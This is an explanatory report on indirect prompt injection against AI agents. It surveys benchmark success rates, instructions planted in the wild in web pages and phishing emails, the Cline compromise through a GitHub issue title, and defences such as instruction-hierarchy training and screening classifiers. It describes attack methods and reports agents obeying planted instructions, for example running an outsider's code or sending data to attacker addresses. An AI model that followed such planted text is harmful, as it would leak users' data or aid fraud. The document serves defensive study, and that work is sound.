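Nassi and colleagues list 14 threats, but they took one from earlier work and described another, a worm, without building it. They rated ten of the 14 as high risk or worse. They rated likelihood by averaging six scores from 0 to 3, for equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge, preparation time and the user's involvement. By their description, a typical attack scores (3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5, which counts as "very likely". They estimated that their proposed defences would reduce this to (1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 6 = 1.17, or "unlikely", and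 lower the worst risks from critical to medium.

That improvement is a judgement, which the researchers did not test, about how hard attackers would have to work. It is also fragile, because the "unlikely" range ends at 1.2. One more point on any of the six scores except opportunity, which is already at the maximum, would make the attacks "moderately likely" and raise the worst risks to high.

The researchers reported their findings to Google in February 2025. Before publication, Google added confirmations for sensitive actions and classifiers to detect injections, and made its handling of links stricter. In its statement, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed demonstrations on working products. They report no attacks on other people.

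### Finding everything the attack changed

After a single leak, the victim can close the route, replace any exposed passwords and warn the people affected. The victim can't get the stolen copy back, but their own files are still correct. If the attack also wrote data, the victim has to find out what changed as well.

Nassi and colleagues suggest that assistants report every action they take and offer a button to reverse it. The button can restore a deleted appointment if the user sees the report in time. It can just as easily close a window that the assistant opened, but that doesn't undo a burglary that happened while the window was open.

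Suppose the email assistant reads a hostile message on Monday. It changes the saved contract, adds an instruction to its notes and sends the supplier a false delivery date. The user finds out on Friday. Deleting the message would undo none of this, and a replacement model would read the same notes. Restoring Thursday's backup would bring back the altered contract and the instruction, and restoring Sunday's would remove both but also lose the week's legitimate work.

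Matsuoka recommends roughly this order of work:

1. Take away the agent's powers. Cancel its credentials, stop automatic forwarding and synchronisation, and make shared storage read-only. This helps even before anyone knows where the instruction is.
2. Preserve the logs and record the exact state of every component, including memories, search indexes, startup files and add-ons.
3. Rebuild each component from a source known to be clean.
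4. Make sure that other agents and backups do not bring the instruction back.
5. Issue new credentials, test the system, and restore its network and messaging access in stages.

Memory is especially hard to rebuild. Restoring the whole database may restore the planted entry too, so Matsuoka advises reconstructing the memory from records that show where each entry came from. That is possible only if the software kept such records before the attack, in logs the agent could not alter. If a summary has mixed one hostile page with ten honest ones, the safest course is to discard all of it, including the honest material. Backups need similar protection because an agent might be able to edit or delete them, so Matsuoka wants at least one copy kept offline or under separate control.

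These steps come from an analysis of how the attacks work, and Matsuoka did not test how well the steps work in practice. They also cover only the victim's own systems. The supplier may have entered the false date in a schedule or forwarded it to a haulier, and the supplier's assistant may have saved it. Each recipient has to search their own files and any assistant memory, and can't begin until someone tells them that the message was false.

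## How often do such attacks succeed against current models?

In tests published in 2026, headline success rates for indirect prompt injection ranged from 0.1% to 81%, and much of that gap comes from differences between the tests rather than the models. The 0.1% is for a single attempt against Claude Fable 5.1, one of Anthropic's strongest models. The 81% is for up to five attempts against Google's Gemini 3 Flash, in scenarios the researchers had kept because the attacks had already worked on another model.

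### How a benchmark works

A benchmark is a set of test cases that researchers run on several models under the same conditions. For indirect prompt injection, each case has four parts:

- *A benign user task*: the user asks the email assistant to answer a supplier.
- *A poisoned tool result*: one of the messages in the inbox contains a planted instruction.
- *An attacker's goal*: the assistant should send the contract to a particular address.
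- *A judge*: a program or a second language model examines the run and decides whether that happened.

Benchmarks usually use mock services, so the agent sends no real mail. *AgentLAB*, a benchmark by Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), pairs every task with the sequence of tool calls needed to complete it, and the judge compares the agent's actions with that sequence.

The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the attacker's goal was achieved. Researchers also need to measure how often the agent finishes the user's task, because an agent that refused every request would be safe but useless. Some also report a joint score, the share of cases in which the attack failed and the agent finished the user's task. If the attack fails in 95 of 100 cases and the agent finishes 80 tasks, the joint score could be anywhere from 75% to 80%, depending on how many of the five successful attacks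 occurred in cases where the agent also finished the task.

### Why the older tests became too easy

Two benchmarks from 2024, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, became models for later tests. InjecAgent measured how often agents with tools followed malicious instructions written from fixed templates. AgentDojo had 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases in four simulated environments.

Fixed attacks become less informative as models learn to resist them. *GPT-Red* (2026), a post about an automated attacker OpenAI trains its models against, reports that OpenAI's latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests, meaning they score too close to perfect for the tests to show which model is better. OpenAI has since dropped two of its own older injection tests for the same reason.

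Jiang and colleagues also argue that a single planted instruction is too simple a test. In one of their attacks, product descriptions gradually steer a shopping agent away from the cheapest item and towards a brand, though no single description looks hostile. In another, the attacker splits the goal into small tool calls and gives the agent a plausible reason to go from the user's task to each call. They report that most of the agents they tested were still vulnerable to these gradual attacks. But two of their five attack types assume a malicious user, so their overall results don't measure indirect injection alone.

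### Vague requests to business services

*AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) tested eight models on 24 business services, including Gmail, Slack, Salesforce and Jira. Its 215 scenarios exploit requests that leave something unspecified. For example, a user asks the agent to update a customer's record and email a summary to the account's owner, but doesn't give the owner's address. The attacker has planted a note in the record that supplies the attacker's address instead.

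In most of the test's scenarios, the attacker tries to make the agent send something to the wrong recipient, put the attacker's wording in a message to the right recipient, or include the attacker's link in its answer to the user. The third type of attack accounts for roughly four in ten scenarios and is the mildest, since the user still has to click the link.

A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, played the attacker. It wrote new text for each run and had up to five attempts at each scenario, with the judge's comments on the earlier failures. These were the results without any added protection:

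| Models | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32% |
| GPT-5.4 (three versions) | 64% to 73% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% |
| Gemini 3 and 3.1 (three versions) | 79% to 81% |

These rates are upper bounds, because Dingeto and Leeney pre-selected the scenarios for success. They started with 1,731 candidates and kept only the 648 in which an attack on Haiku had worked, at least partly, during development. They cut these to 258 to balance the mix of services and attack types, and ran out of time after testing 215. Haiku's success rate on all 1,731 candidates, about 37%, isn't a fair estimate either, since many of the rejected scenarios were defective and named tools that didn't exist.

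The headline rates also include partial successes, in which the attack changed what the agent did but didn't fully achieve its goal. Counting them raises the rate more for some models than for others. When Dingeto and Leeney reran attacks that had worked before, GPT-5.4-mini's rate was 86% with partial successes and 62% without them.

Dingeto and Leeney trust the ranking of the models more than the absolute rates. Sonnet's lead over the GPT and Gemini models is large enough to take seriously, though its 47-point lead over Haiku is harder to interpret. The researchers attribute that gap mainly to differences in safety training, but scenarios chosen because they had fooled Haiku will make Haiku look worse than the other models.

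Haiku was also the judge, which could have biased the results, so the researchers had GPT-5.4 judge 178 attempts again. The two judges agreed on whether harm had occurred in 92% of them. In 11 of the 14 disagreements, GPT-5.4 found harm and Haiku didn't, so if anything, Haiku undercounted harm. The researchers' commercial interest is another reason for caution. Both work for StackOne, a company that connects agents to business software, and their paper introduces a detector, AgentRedGuard, which looks more valuable the higher the unprotected rates are.

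In a separate set of 50 scenarios, content from one service steered an action in another, such as a note in a customer database that leads the agent to send an email. The attack succeeded against Haiku in 68% of these, compared with 80% of the main set. Dingeto and Leeney report no rate for other models on this set. The Haiku result shows that an attacker doesn't need to plant text in the service where the harm will occur. A company that guards its mail system closely could still lose data through it because of a comment in its project tracker.

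### Requests that set explicit limits

In two other types of attack, the planted text asks the agent to change an extra field in a record or to call one more tool. These attacks succeeded in 0% to 2% of cases on every model. In those scenarios, the user had set a limit, such as asking the agent to update a ticket's description but not its priority or status.

This suggests that users can get real protection just by writing more precise requests. But the researchers compared different types of attack, not the same task with and without the limit, so the limit may not explain all of the difference. A limit also covers only the actions it mentions. In one of the link scenarios, the user tells the agent not to change any calendar events or send any email, but the agent can obey both rules and still put the attacker's link in its summary of the week.

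### OpenClaw on a real machine

Mock services leave out much of what is on a working computer, such as saved files, logins and messages from real chat programs. For *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) therefore ran the general-purpose agent OpenClaw on a rented server with live test accounts. The agent had a Gmail inbox, WhatsApp, Slack and Telegram accounts, a web browser and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance.

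The attacker had five possible goals:

- find information about the wallet in the agent's files and email it out;
- switch off the firewall and automatic security updates;
- download and run the attacker's program;
- send a summary of the private inbox to a stranger;
- transfer cryptocurrency to the attacker.

The researchers combined these goals with different channels and ways of presenting the attack, which gave 169 workable cases. A language model judged each run. Where the goal would leave traces, the researchers also checked the sent mail, transaction records or firewall settings. A case counted as a success only if the planted text had influenced the agent and the goal had been achieved, so the agent's own mistakes did not count.

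The last row of this table is a recalculation from the published results. The others are the researchers' own.

| Where the attack was planted | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chats (15 cases) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email (50) | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Local documents (50) | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
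| Links to code repositories (4) | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Online tutorials (50) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| All 169 cases | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |
| All except group chats (154) | 1.9% | 8.4% | 20.1% | 20.8% | 22.7% |

All five models failed every time in group chats. The researchers traced this to OpenClaw, which labelled tool results as tool results but labelled messages from any group member as coming from the user. A stranger's command therefore reached the model with the user's authority. An attacker in a group chat also addresses the agent directly, so this is closer to a missing access check than to the hidden instructions in the other rows. A better model would have trouble fixing it, because OpenClaw doesn't tell the model which messages actually came from the user.

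Eighteen attacks succeeded against Opus 4.6, 15 of them through group chats. Excluding group-chat attacks, its rate drops from 10.7% to 1.9%, while GPT-5.3-Codex's is still 20.1%. These lower rates are more useful than the official totals to a company choosing a model for an agent that reads email and files.

The totals also depend on how many cases each channel contributed. There were 50 cases using online tutorials, where attacks rarely worked, but only four using repository links, where they nearly always worked. If each of the table's five channels counted equally, Opus 4.6's rate would be 30%. Four cases are enough to show that attacks through repository links can work, but too few to estimate how often. Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban acknowledge this, and say they have not yet measured how much the results vary between repeated runs.

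### The developers' own figures

Model developers publish safety results in documents called system cards. Anthropic and OpenAI both use a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, which runs public competitions in attacking agents, including the one Dziemian and colleagues described. Gray Swan tests new models with attacks that worked on many different models. The attacks' goals include stealing or destroying data, taking over a system and making unauthorised payments.

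These are the estimated chances that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario succeeds:

| Model | Success within 15 attempts | Published by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |

The Claude and Gemini figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, dated September 1. Most of the other companies' models in its comparison scored between 24% and 53%. On September 3, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gave the figures for Astra and its predecessor, Sol. By November, Anthropic had released Fable 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, so the Claude results are no longer for Anthropic's newest model.

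The tests described in the two cards differ slightly. Anthropic's used 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, and OpenAI's used 1,810 attacks. OpenAI submitted a version of Astra with its safeguards on. The Claude models ran without their special protections against prompt injection, but with classifiers that screen for other dangers, such as help with cyberattacks. When one of these classifiers is triggered, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable 5.1. This happened in 23% of the runs and in about half of the coding runs.

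Substituting the older model in some runs doesn't seem to have made Fable 5.1 look more resistant than it is. Attacks succeeded once in 1,653 runs against the older model and four times in 5,471 against Fable 5.1. However, the low overall success rate is based on only five successful attacks, so a few more would have raised it noticeably.

Success rates also depended on the kind of work the agent was doing. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 4.1% of scenarios where the agent operated a computer through its screen, 0.3% of coding scenarios and 0.0% of scenarios where it called ordinary tools, as the email assistant does. In February, the technology site VentureBeat reported the same pattern for Opus 4.6, with a much larger gap. Attackers failed in all 200 attempts in a coding environment, but when the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards,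 they succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th.

The evidence here on Google's newer Gemini 4 family comes from the security vendor PromptArmor. The company says *FrontierBreach*, its benchmark of long office tasks, is the only known benchmark in which any attack has succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon. This is good news for Google, although PromptArmor has an interest in presenting its own test as the hardest.

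Indirect attacks by GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol and 0.21% against Astra, a drop of about 94%. Since OpenAI trains its models to resist GPT-Red, they may do better against it than against an unfamiliar attacker. The Gray Swan result is therefore more convincing, and it shows a smaller drop, of about 69%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* adds that such percentages measure how often attempts succeed in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use.

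### Why the figures are so far apart

Attacks succeed much more often when the attacker is persistent. Dingeto and Leeney tested three attackers on 96 of their scenarios. Allowing retries raised the success rate by about 14 points over a single fixed text, and letting the attacker adapt to what had failed added another eight, though the true effect of adapting could be zero. A determined person can raise the rate far more. Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces approval requests with automatic checks, had an attack success rate of 0.00% in a test of 72 scenarios that Anthropic commissioned, but Rehberger then got through in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of targeted attempts, as Heaton (2026) recounts in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*.

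Most benchmark designers also select their attacks, and the selection can favour or handicap a model because attacks developed against one model tend to work best on that model. Anthropic therefore excludes from its comparison any model targeted in the competitions that supplied the attacks. This is fairer, but every model in the comparison then faces attacks designed for other models, whereas a real attacker who knows which assistant a company uses can design attacks for it.

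Adding new attacks can change a model's score even if the model stays the same. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the attack success rate against Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark as 2.0% within 15 attempts, citing the model's system card. The later system card for Fable 5.1 lists Opus 5's rate as 4.8%. Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its reported results between the two cards, which probably explains most of the increase.

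Safeguards around the model also affect the success rate. When Anthropic tested its browser agent with an attacker that combined many known techniques, attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% of the time with improved safeguards. A published rate for "Opus 4.5" could describe the model with or without those safeguards.

The user's task also affects the result. AgentRedBench's requests leave out a detail, such as an address or a format, that the agent has to find somewhere, and the planted text supplies one. An agent is more likely to notice an attack that demands something unrelated to the task. This is probably one reason why Sonnet 4.6 failed in 32% of AgentRedBench's scenarios while Opus 4.6 failed in only 2% of LivePI's email cases, though the models, attackers and number of attempts also differed.

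### What repeated attempts do to a small rate

Attackers can usually try more than once, and sending another email costs almost nothing. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a 1% chance per attempt, each attempt fails with probability 0.99. The chance that 100 in a row fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The same calculation for other rates gives:

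| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99% |

If a model becomes ten times more resistant, an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. This helps a lot against a person who writes each email by hand, but much less against a program that sends thousands.

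Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula can be badly wrong over many attempts. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Starting from the 4.7% rate, the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts, which is close, but 99% for 100, which is much too high.

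The likely explanation is that 4.7% is an average over easy and hard scenarios. Suppose an attack has a 2% chance per attempt in half the scenarios and no chance in the other half. The average is 1%, as in the example above. After 100 attempts, the attacker has succeeded in about 87% of the vulnerable scenarios and none of the others, so the overall rate is 43% instead of 63%. That rate can never exceed 50%, however many attempts the attacker makes.

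This is reassuring for users in the half where attacks are hard, but those in the half where attacks are easy face double the risk that the average suggests, and they generally can't tell which half they are in. An attacker can find out by experiment, and then concentrate on the tasks and tools where attacks work.

A low average success rate can hide a dangerous attack. A rate of 0.1% could mean that every planted message works once in 1,000 tries, or that one message in 1,000 works nearly every time. The second is worse, because an attacker who finds that message can send it to everyone who uses the same assistant.

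The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios. Attacks could still succeed in other scenarios. If one scenario in 50 were vulnerable, a random sample of 129 would include no vulnerable ones about 7% of the time, and attackers don't choose scenarios at random.

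## Have criminals used these attacks?

Fraudsters have planted instructions for AI systems in web pages and emails. It is harder to show that an agent in ordinary use obeyed them, and harder still to show that anyone lost something as a result. Reports of attacks "in the wild" often blur these claims together, so it helps to sort the evidence into three levels:

- *Planted*: someone put hostile instructions where other people's agents could read them.
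- *Obeyed*: an agent in real use followed them.
- *Loss*: somebody lost money, data or control of a system as a result.

Researchers' demonstrations on their own accounts, such as EchoLeak, show what a criminal could do, but they had no victims, so they are not on this scale.

### Instructions planted on web pages

Four studies published in spring 2026 searched for planted instructions on the public web. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *Fooling AI Agents* in March. Google and the security company Forcepoint published their searches in April. In Forcepoint's study, *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, its researcher Sewani analysed ten sites. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) gave the most complete count.

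| Study | Where it looked | Cases | Main aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 42 | The company's own monitoring data | 12 described, no total given | Irrelevant output (28.6%), data destruction (14.2%), getting past AI moderators (9.5%) |
| Google | Monthly snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages | No total given | Pranks, guidance for AI summaries, self-promotion, keeping AI away |
| Sewani | Forcepoint's monitoring data, searched for four stock phrases | 10 sites | Payments, data theft, file deletion, refusals, self-promotion |
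| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl, plus two indexes of internet-connected machines | 15,387 on 11,722 pages | Protecting content, detecting bots, improving someone's reputation |

All four provide evidence that people planted instructions. None documents an agent in real use obeying them.

Much of the planted text isn't criminal. Khodayari and colleagues found instructions on 9,676 pages in the Common Crawl part of their data, or about eight pages in every million. The sites' own operators had written 81% of these instructions. Across the whole collection, about 4,000 instructions were meant to protect a site's content from AI, 3,000 to expose automated visitors, and 1,500 to manipulate somebody's reputation. The most widely used template is only an instruction to return random numbers.

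Google found a similar mixture. One site tried to lure agents to a page that never finishes loading, presumably to waste their resources. A few instructions were meant to steal data, but the example Google gave was a site owner's experiment. Others told the agent to delete every file on the user's machine, which Google thought unlikely to work. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced data-theft techniques that researchers had published in 2025.

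Google also reported that its malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The trend may be real, but it is hard to interpret without the underlying counts. Common Crawl's snapshots vary between 2 and 3 billion pages, and Google does not mention adjusting for their size.

The most determined attempt in these studies came from a scam page advertising "military glasses", with a fake discount and fake customer comments. Unit 42 found 24 separate injection attempts on the page, meant to make an AI system that reviews advertisements approve it. The scammers hid the text in many ways, so that if a security tool caught one copy, another might still reach the model. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which this kind of attack had worked on an ad reviewer in real use.

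Unit 42 and Sewani both write that criminals are "actively" weaponising indirect prompt injection. Both show criminals planting instructions. But Unit 42 rates an attack's severity by what the attacker wanted, so a hidden line telling an agent to delete its database counts as critical even if no agent would follow it. Sewani writes that every case ends in a real-world action, but shows no agent taking one.

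The two companies' lists also overlap, since both include a page that tells agents to send $5,000 through PayPal. One of Sewani's other cases asks for an API key, a password that programs use, but also tells the AI not to reveal "the flag". That is the usual name for the hidden answer in a hacking puzzle, so the page may be part of a game.

Khodayari and colleagues tested whether such text works by running 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing it. The highest compliance rate was 8%, among smaller models that received the page as plain text. When the page kept more of its original structure, compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. These results suggest that most such text now on the web would fail. But the trials were laboratory tests of summaries, so they don't show how often an agent with tools would do something harmful.

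### Emails written for two readers

Email suits a criminal better than the open web because the attacker can choose a victim and send a message straight to the inbox that the victim's assistant reads. By July 2025, Barracuda, a company that sells email security, was reporting malicious prompts hidden in harmless-looking emails in its *Threat Spotlight*.

For the next year, most such emails seem to have been aimed at security software. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes a fake Booking.com invoice, sent in September 2025, whose hidden text told AI scanners to classify it as harmless. In June 2026, Scholten and Filar reported that attempts to fool AI security tools made up almost all the prompt injections their company, Sublime Security, had seen in the wild (*Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*). A scanner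 fooled this way lets a phishing email through, which helps the criminal but doesn't use an assistant's permissions against its user.

In October 2026, two companies reported emails aimed at AI assistants as well as people. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises Barracuda's findings. The email Barracuda analysed came from a public-sector domain and looked like internal correspondence. It had a password-protected attachment, which email scanners have trouble opening, and gave the reader the password in the message. It also contained hidden text meant to make an assistant's summary present the email as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda didn't say how large the campaign was, and Mascellino doesn't report any assistant obeying the hidden text.

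Barracuda also described an invoice email with a hidden instruction telling the assistant to add a false task to its summary. The task was to change a supplier's payment details. Even an assistant that can't send anything could aid this fraud, because it only has to include the false task in its summary, and an employee would make the payment.

The other campaign dates from October 22. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) reports that Sublime Security saw invoices for about $88,000, supposedly from a North American cybersecurity company. Most went to financial controllers. The emails were disguised as messages from the target's own chief executive or co-founder, included invented earlier replies, and offered a 10% discount that would soon expire. They also contained invisible instructions for agents that summarise or act on email. Sublime Security published its own report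 four days later.

Sublime's observation is strong evidence that fraudsters planted instructions for email agents, but it doesn't show that an agent followed them. Even a payment wouldn't prove that the hidden text had worked, because the invoice could also deceive a controller who had no AI assistant.

Invisible text alone isn't proof of prompt injection either. In September 2026, Microsoft (2026) described a large phishing campaign that used invisible characters of a kind that prompt injection research had made popular. The attackers used them to break up words that email filters look for, not to instruct an AI. Counting every email with hidden characters as an attack on AI assistants would have greatly overestimated the threat.

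### The Cline compromise

On February 17, 2026, someone published an unauthorised version of Cline, an AI coding tool with about 5 million installs. This incident is the best-documented one that may have been a complete attack, from a planted instruction to a loss.

Cline's developers had set up an agent in December 2025 to sort the issues filed on the project's GitHub page. It ran on Claude Opus 4.5, and the software put each issue's title straight into its prompt. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue and the agent could run commands on the temporary machine where it worked.

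The agent had no permission to change Cline's code and lacked the access keys for publishing new versions. But its workflow shared a cache of reusable files with another workflow that had those keys and built a new release every night. Both workflows stored their third-party code under the same name in that cache (Willison, 2026), so an attacker who controlled the agent could plant files there and wait for the nightly release to load them.

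The security researcher Adnan Khan found this flaw and reported it to Cline on January 1. *Clinejection* (2026) reports that Khan tried several more times to reach the company and got no substantive reply. He published the details on February 9, and Cline removed the agent within half an hour.

Somebody else had already found the flaw. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered a deleted issue from an archive of public GitHub activity. An account whose name imitated one of GitHub's own accounts had opened the issue on January 28, with an instruction in the title, and closed it about five minutes later. The wording was copied from Khan's tests. Khan had run those tests on a separate copy of the project, as noted in a statement in the AI Incident Database, but that copy was public.

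The evidence differs from stage to stage:

| Stage | What made it possible | Evidence that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider's instruction reached the agent. | Anyone could open an issue. | Bargury recovered the issue. |
| The agent ran the outsider's code. | The agent could run commands. | Claude did so in every one of Khan's tests on the copy. |
| That code tampered with the nightly release. | The two workflows shared a cache. | Releases failed between January 31 and February 3 in a way that Khan recognised as a sign of tampering. |
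| The outsider obtained a publishing token. | The nightly workflow held tokens that could also publish ordinary releases. | Someone used the token on February 17. |
| An altered version reached users. | Cline deleted the wrong token on February 9 and left the exposed one active. | Cline compared the altered package with the previous release. |

The least certain step in the attack is whether the agent obeyed the instructions in the January issue. It very likely did, but the published evidence is circumstantial. Bargury identifies the issue as the way in. Khan calls the agent the most obvious path but says the attacker's actual route is unclear. Cline describes the flaw and the misuse of the token but doesn't state outright that the issue led to the theft. None of the three accounts includes a log of Claude running the attacker's code on the real project. However, the same model had followed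 nearly the same text in Khan's tests, signs of tampering appeared three days after the issue, and none of the accounts proposes another route.

The altered version was available for about eight hours. It differed from the previous release only in its version number and one added step, which installed OpenClaw, the general-purpose agent, on the user's computer. The attack affected only Cline's command-line tool, not the more widely used editor extensions. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays an estimate of about 4,000 downloads. The number of computers could be lower, since one computer may download a package several times.

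Cline reports that nobody accessed user data and that OpenClaw poses no security risk. The second claim understates the risk, because OpenClaw has the lethal trifecta by default, though an installed copy can't do anything until it runs. The confirmed harm was that Cline lost control of a publishing token and users got unwanted software on their machines. An attacker could have used the same token to send those users malware.

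It is also uncertain whether this counts as a criminal attack. Bargury concludes that the evidence fits a research demonstration better than a malicious campaign. A day earlier, the same account had probed a test project set up by the software company New Relic. Bargury takes this as a sign of someone who hunts for flaws to collect rewards. But nobody had authorised this person to take Cline's token or install software on strangers' computers.

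Cline has since removed the agent, stopped using caches in workflows that handle publishing credentials, and replaced its long-lived npm tokens. It compares its original setup to letting every GitHub user run commands on its machines.

### Few proven losses, and few traces

A sceptic can reasonably conclude that criminals have so far gained little from indirect prompt injection. The research has been public for years, yet most of the instructions they plant are crude. Ordinary phishing still works, and it doesn't require the victim to have a suitable AI assistant with the right permissions. Google gives a similar explanation, that attackers used to consider these attacks exotic and AI systems too unreliable to carry them out. It expects this to change as agents become more capable and criminals use AI to automate their own work.

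These searches give a fair picture of crude instructions on public pages, but they would tend to miss skilled or targeted attacks. Google, Forcepoint, and Khodayari and colleagues all began with known phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. An email that reads like ordinary business correspondence, such as the one Aim Security wrote for EchoLeak, would not match those phrases. Common Crawl also contains no private email and little social media.

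Victims may also not notice a successful attack, since a hijacked agent sends mail under the user's name and may not mention it. Even a company looking for an intrusion can miss the signs. On February 11, Cline told Khan that it had revoked every exposed token and found no unauthorised releases, but it had missed a token, which somebody used six days later.

Bargury could reconstruct that attack only because GitHub activity is public and an outside archive had kept a copy of the deleted issue. Private mailboxes have no such archive, so if an attacker's email made an assistant forward a contract and then delete the message, investigators would depend on whatever records the assistant's software and the mail provider had kept.

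None of this is evidence that hidden losses exist, and some kinds of loss would be hard to hide. A company that pays a false invoice for $88,000 will probably notice when it checks its accounts, but it may record the loss as ordinary invoice fraud unless somebody asks what the assistant told the controller about the email. Data theft is easier to miss because the victim still has the original.

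## Can better models, detectors or human approval stop the attack?

Four defences rely on a model's or a person's judgement to distinguish an attacker's instruction, or the action it leads to, from legitimate work.

| Defence | Who judges | What they judge |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-hierarchy training | The agent's own model | Which instructions in the context window to follow |
| Screening | A second, usually smaller model | Whether a tool result contains an attack |
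| Checking the cause of a tool call | The agent's model, run a second time | Whether the user's request alone would have led to the call |
| Approval | The user, or a model in the user's place | Whether the action should go ahead |

All four stop many attacks but also make mistakes. Enforced limits on permissions and data flow, by contrast, hold even when an attacker has fooled the model.

### Training a model to rank instructions by origin

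In April 2024, OpenAI proposed training models to rank instructions by their source. Willison (2024) noted that the company wanted models to consider whether a lower-ranked instruction fits the higher-ranked ones, rather than reject every lower-ranked instruction, because some are harmless. He also reported that Rehberger tried common injections that July on GPT-4o-mini, which had this training, and found that the training made little difference.

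*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) expresses OpenAI's current ranking of instruction sources (system, developer, user, tool) as an exact rule. The rule starts with every response the model could give, then goes through the sources from highest to lowest, keeping only the responses that satisfy each source's instructions. If a source's instructions would leave no responses, the rule skips that source.

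Taken literally, this rule doesn't exclude a planted instruction that is compatible with the user's request. Suppose the user asks the email assistant to answer the supplier, and an attacker has planted an instruction to send the contract to another address as well. The assistant can do both, so the two don't conflict. OpenAI's post about the research, *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), adds that a model should ignore malicious instructions in tool results. But unless the developer has already forbidden such emails, the model must first recognise that the instruction is malicious.

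Each training task has a high-ranked instruction that a short program can check, such as "never reveal a PIN". A second model plays the attacker and writes a lower-ranked message meant to make the first model disobey. It can test and revise its drafts, so the attacks get harder as the first model improves. The first model earns a reward only if its answer still obeys the high-ranked instruction.

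A model could do well on many of these tasks by refusing any request that mentions a PIN. Guo and colleagues therefore included tasks in which the PIN isn't secret and refusing counts as a failure. When they left those tasks out, the model's helpfulness score fell from 0.77 to 0.61.

They used the full set of tasks to train a version of GPT-5 Mini. On OpenAI's internal set of fixed injections, the share of attacks the model resisted rose from 44% to 100%. The researchers also recruited 127 people to attack the models, offered bounties for success and let them revise their attacks. The attackers succeeded in 36.2% of their tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one. When another copy of the trained model checked each answer, their success rate fell to 7.1%.

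The results with human attackers are more informative than the perfect score, which came from fixed attacks that couldn't adapt. But the human attackers worked on tasks like the one with the PIN, not on an agent with tools, so their results may not carry over to agents. TechRepublic reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed against direct injection but failed more often when attacks arrived through tools.

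The training slightly reduced the model's quality in ordinary conversation. Its scores on science and mathematics questions hardly changed, but its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%, and its user-preference score fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

Using a more capable model doesn't reliably stop the attack. *INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models over nearly 42,000 attack runs and found that greater capability did not by itself make a model more resistant. Of the defences it tested, strengthening the agent's instructions helped most, though the effect on ordinary work varied between models.

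### Screening what the agent reads

A classifier can check each tool result before the agent's model sees it. Dingeto and Leeney built one called AgentRedGuard alongside AgentRedBench, the benchmark on which 32% to 81% of attacks succeeded against unprotected models. They trained AgentRedGuard, a small language model with 142 million parameters, on 660 tool results that contained attacks and 3,070 that didn't. It estimates the probability that a new result contains an attack, and the software withholds the result from the agent if that probability exceeds 50%.

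To measure the benefit, they took scenarios in which an attack had worked at least once and ran the same planted text with and without the guard:

| Model | Attack success without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87.1% | 11.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 85.7% | 10.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.9% | 10.9% |

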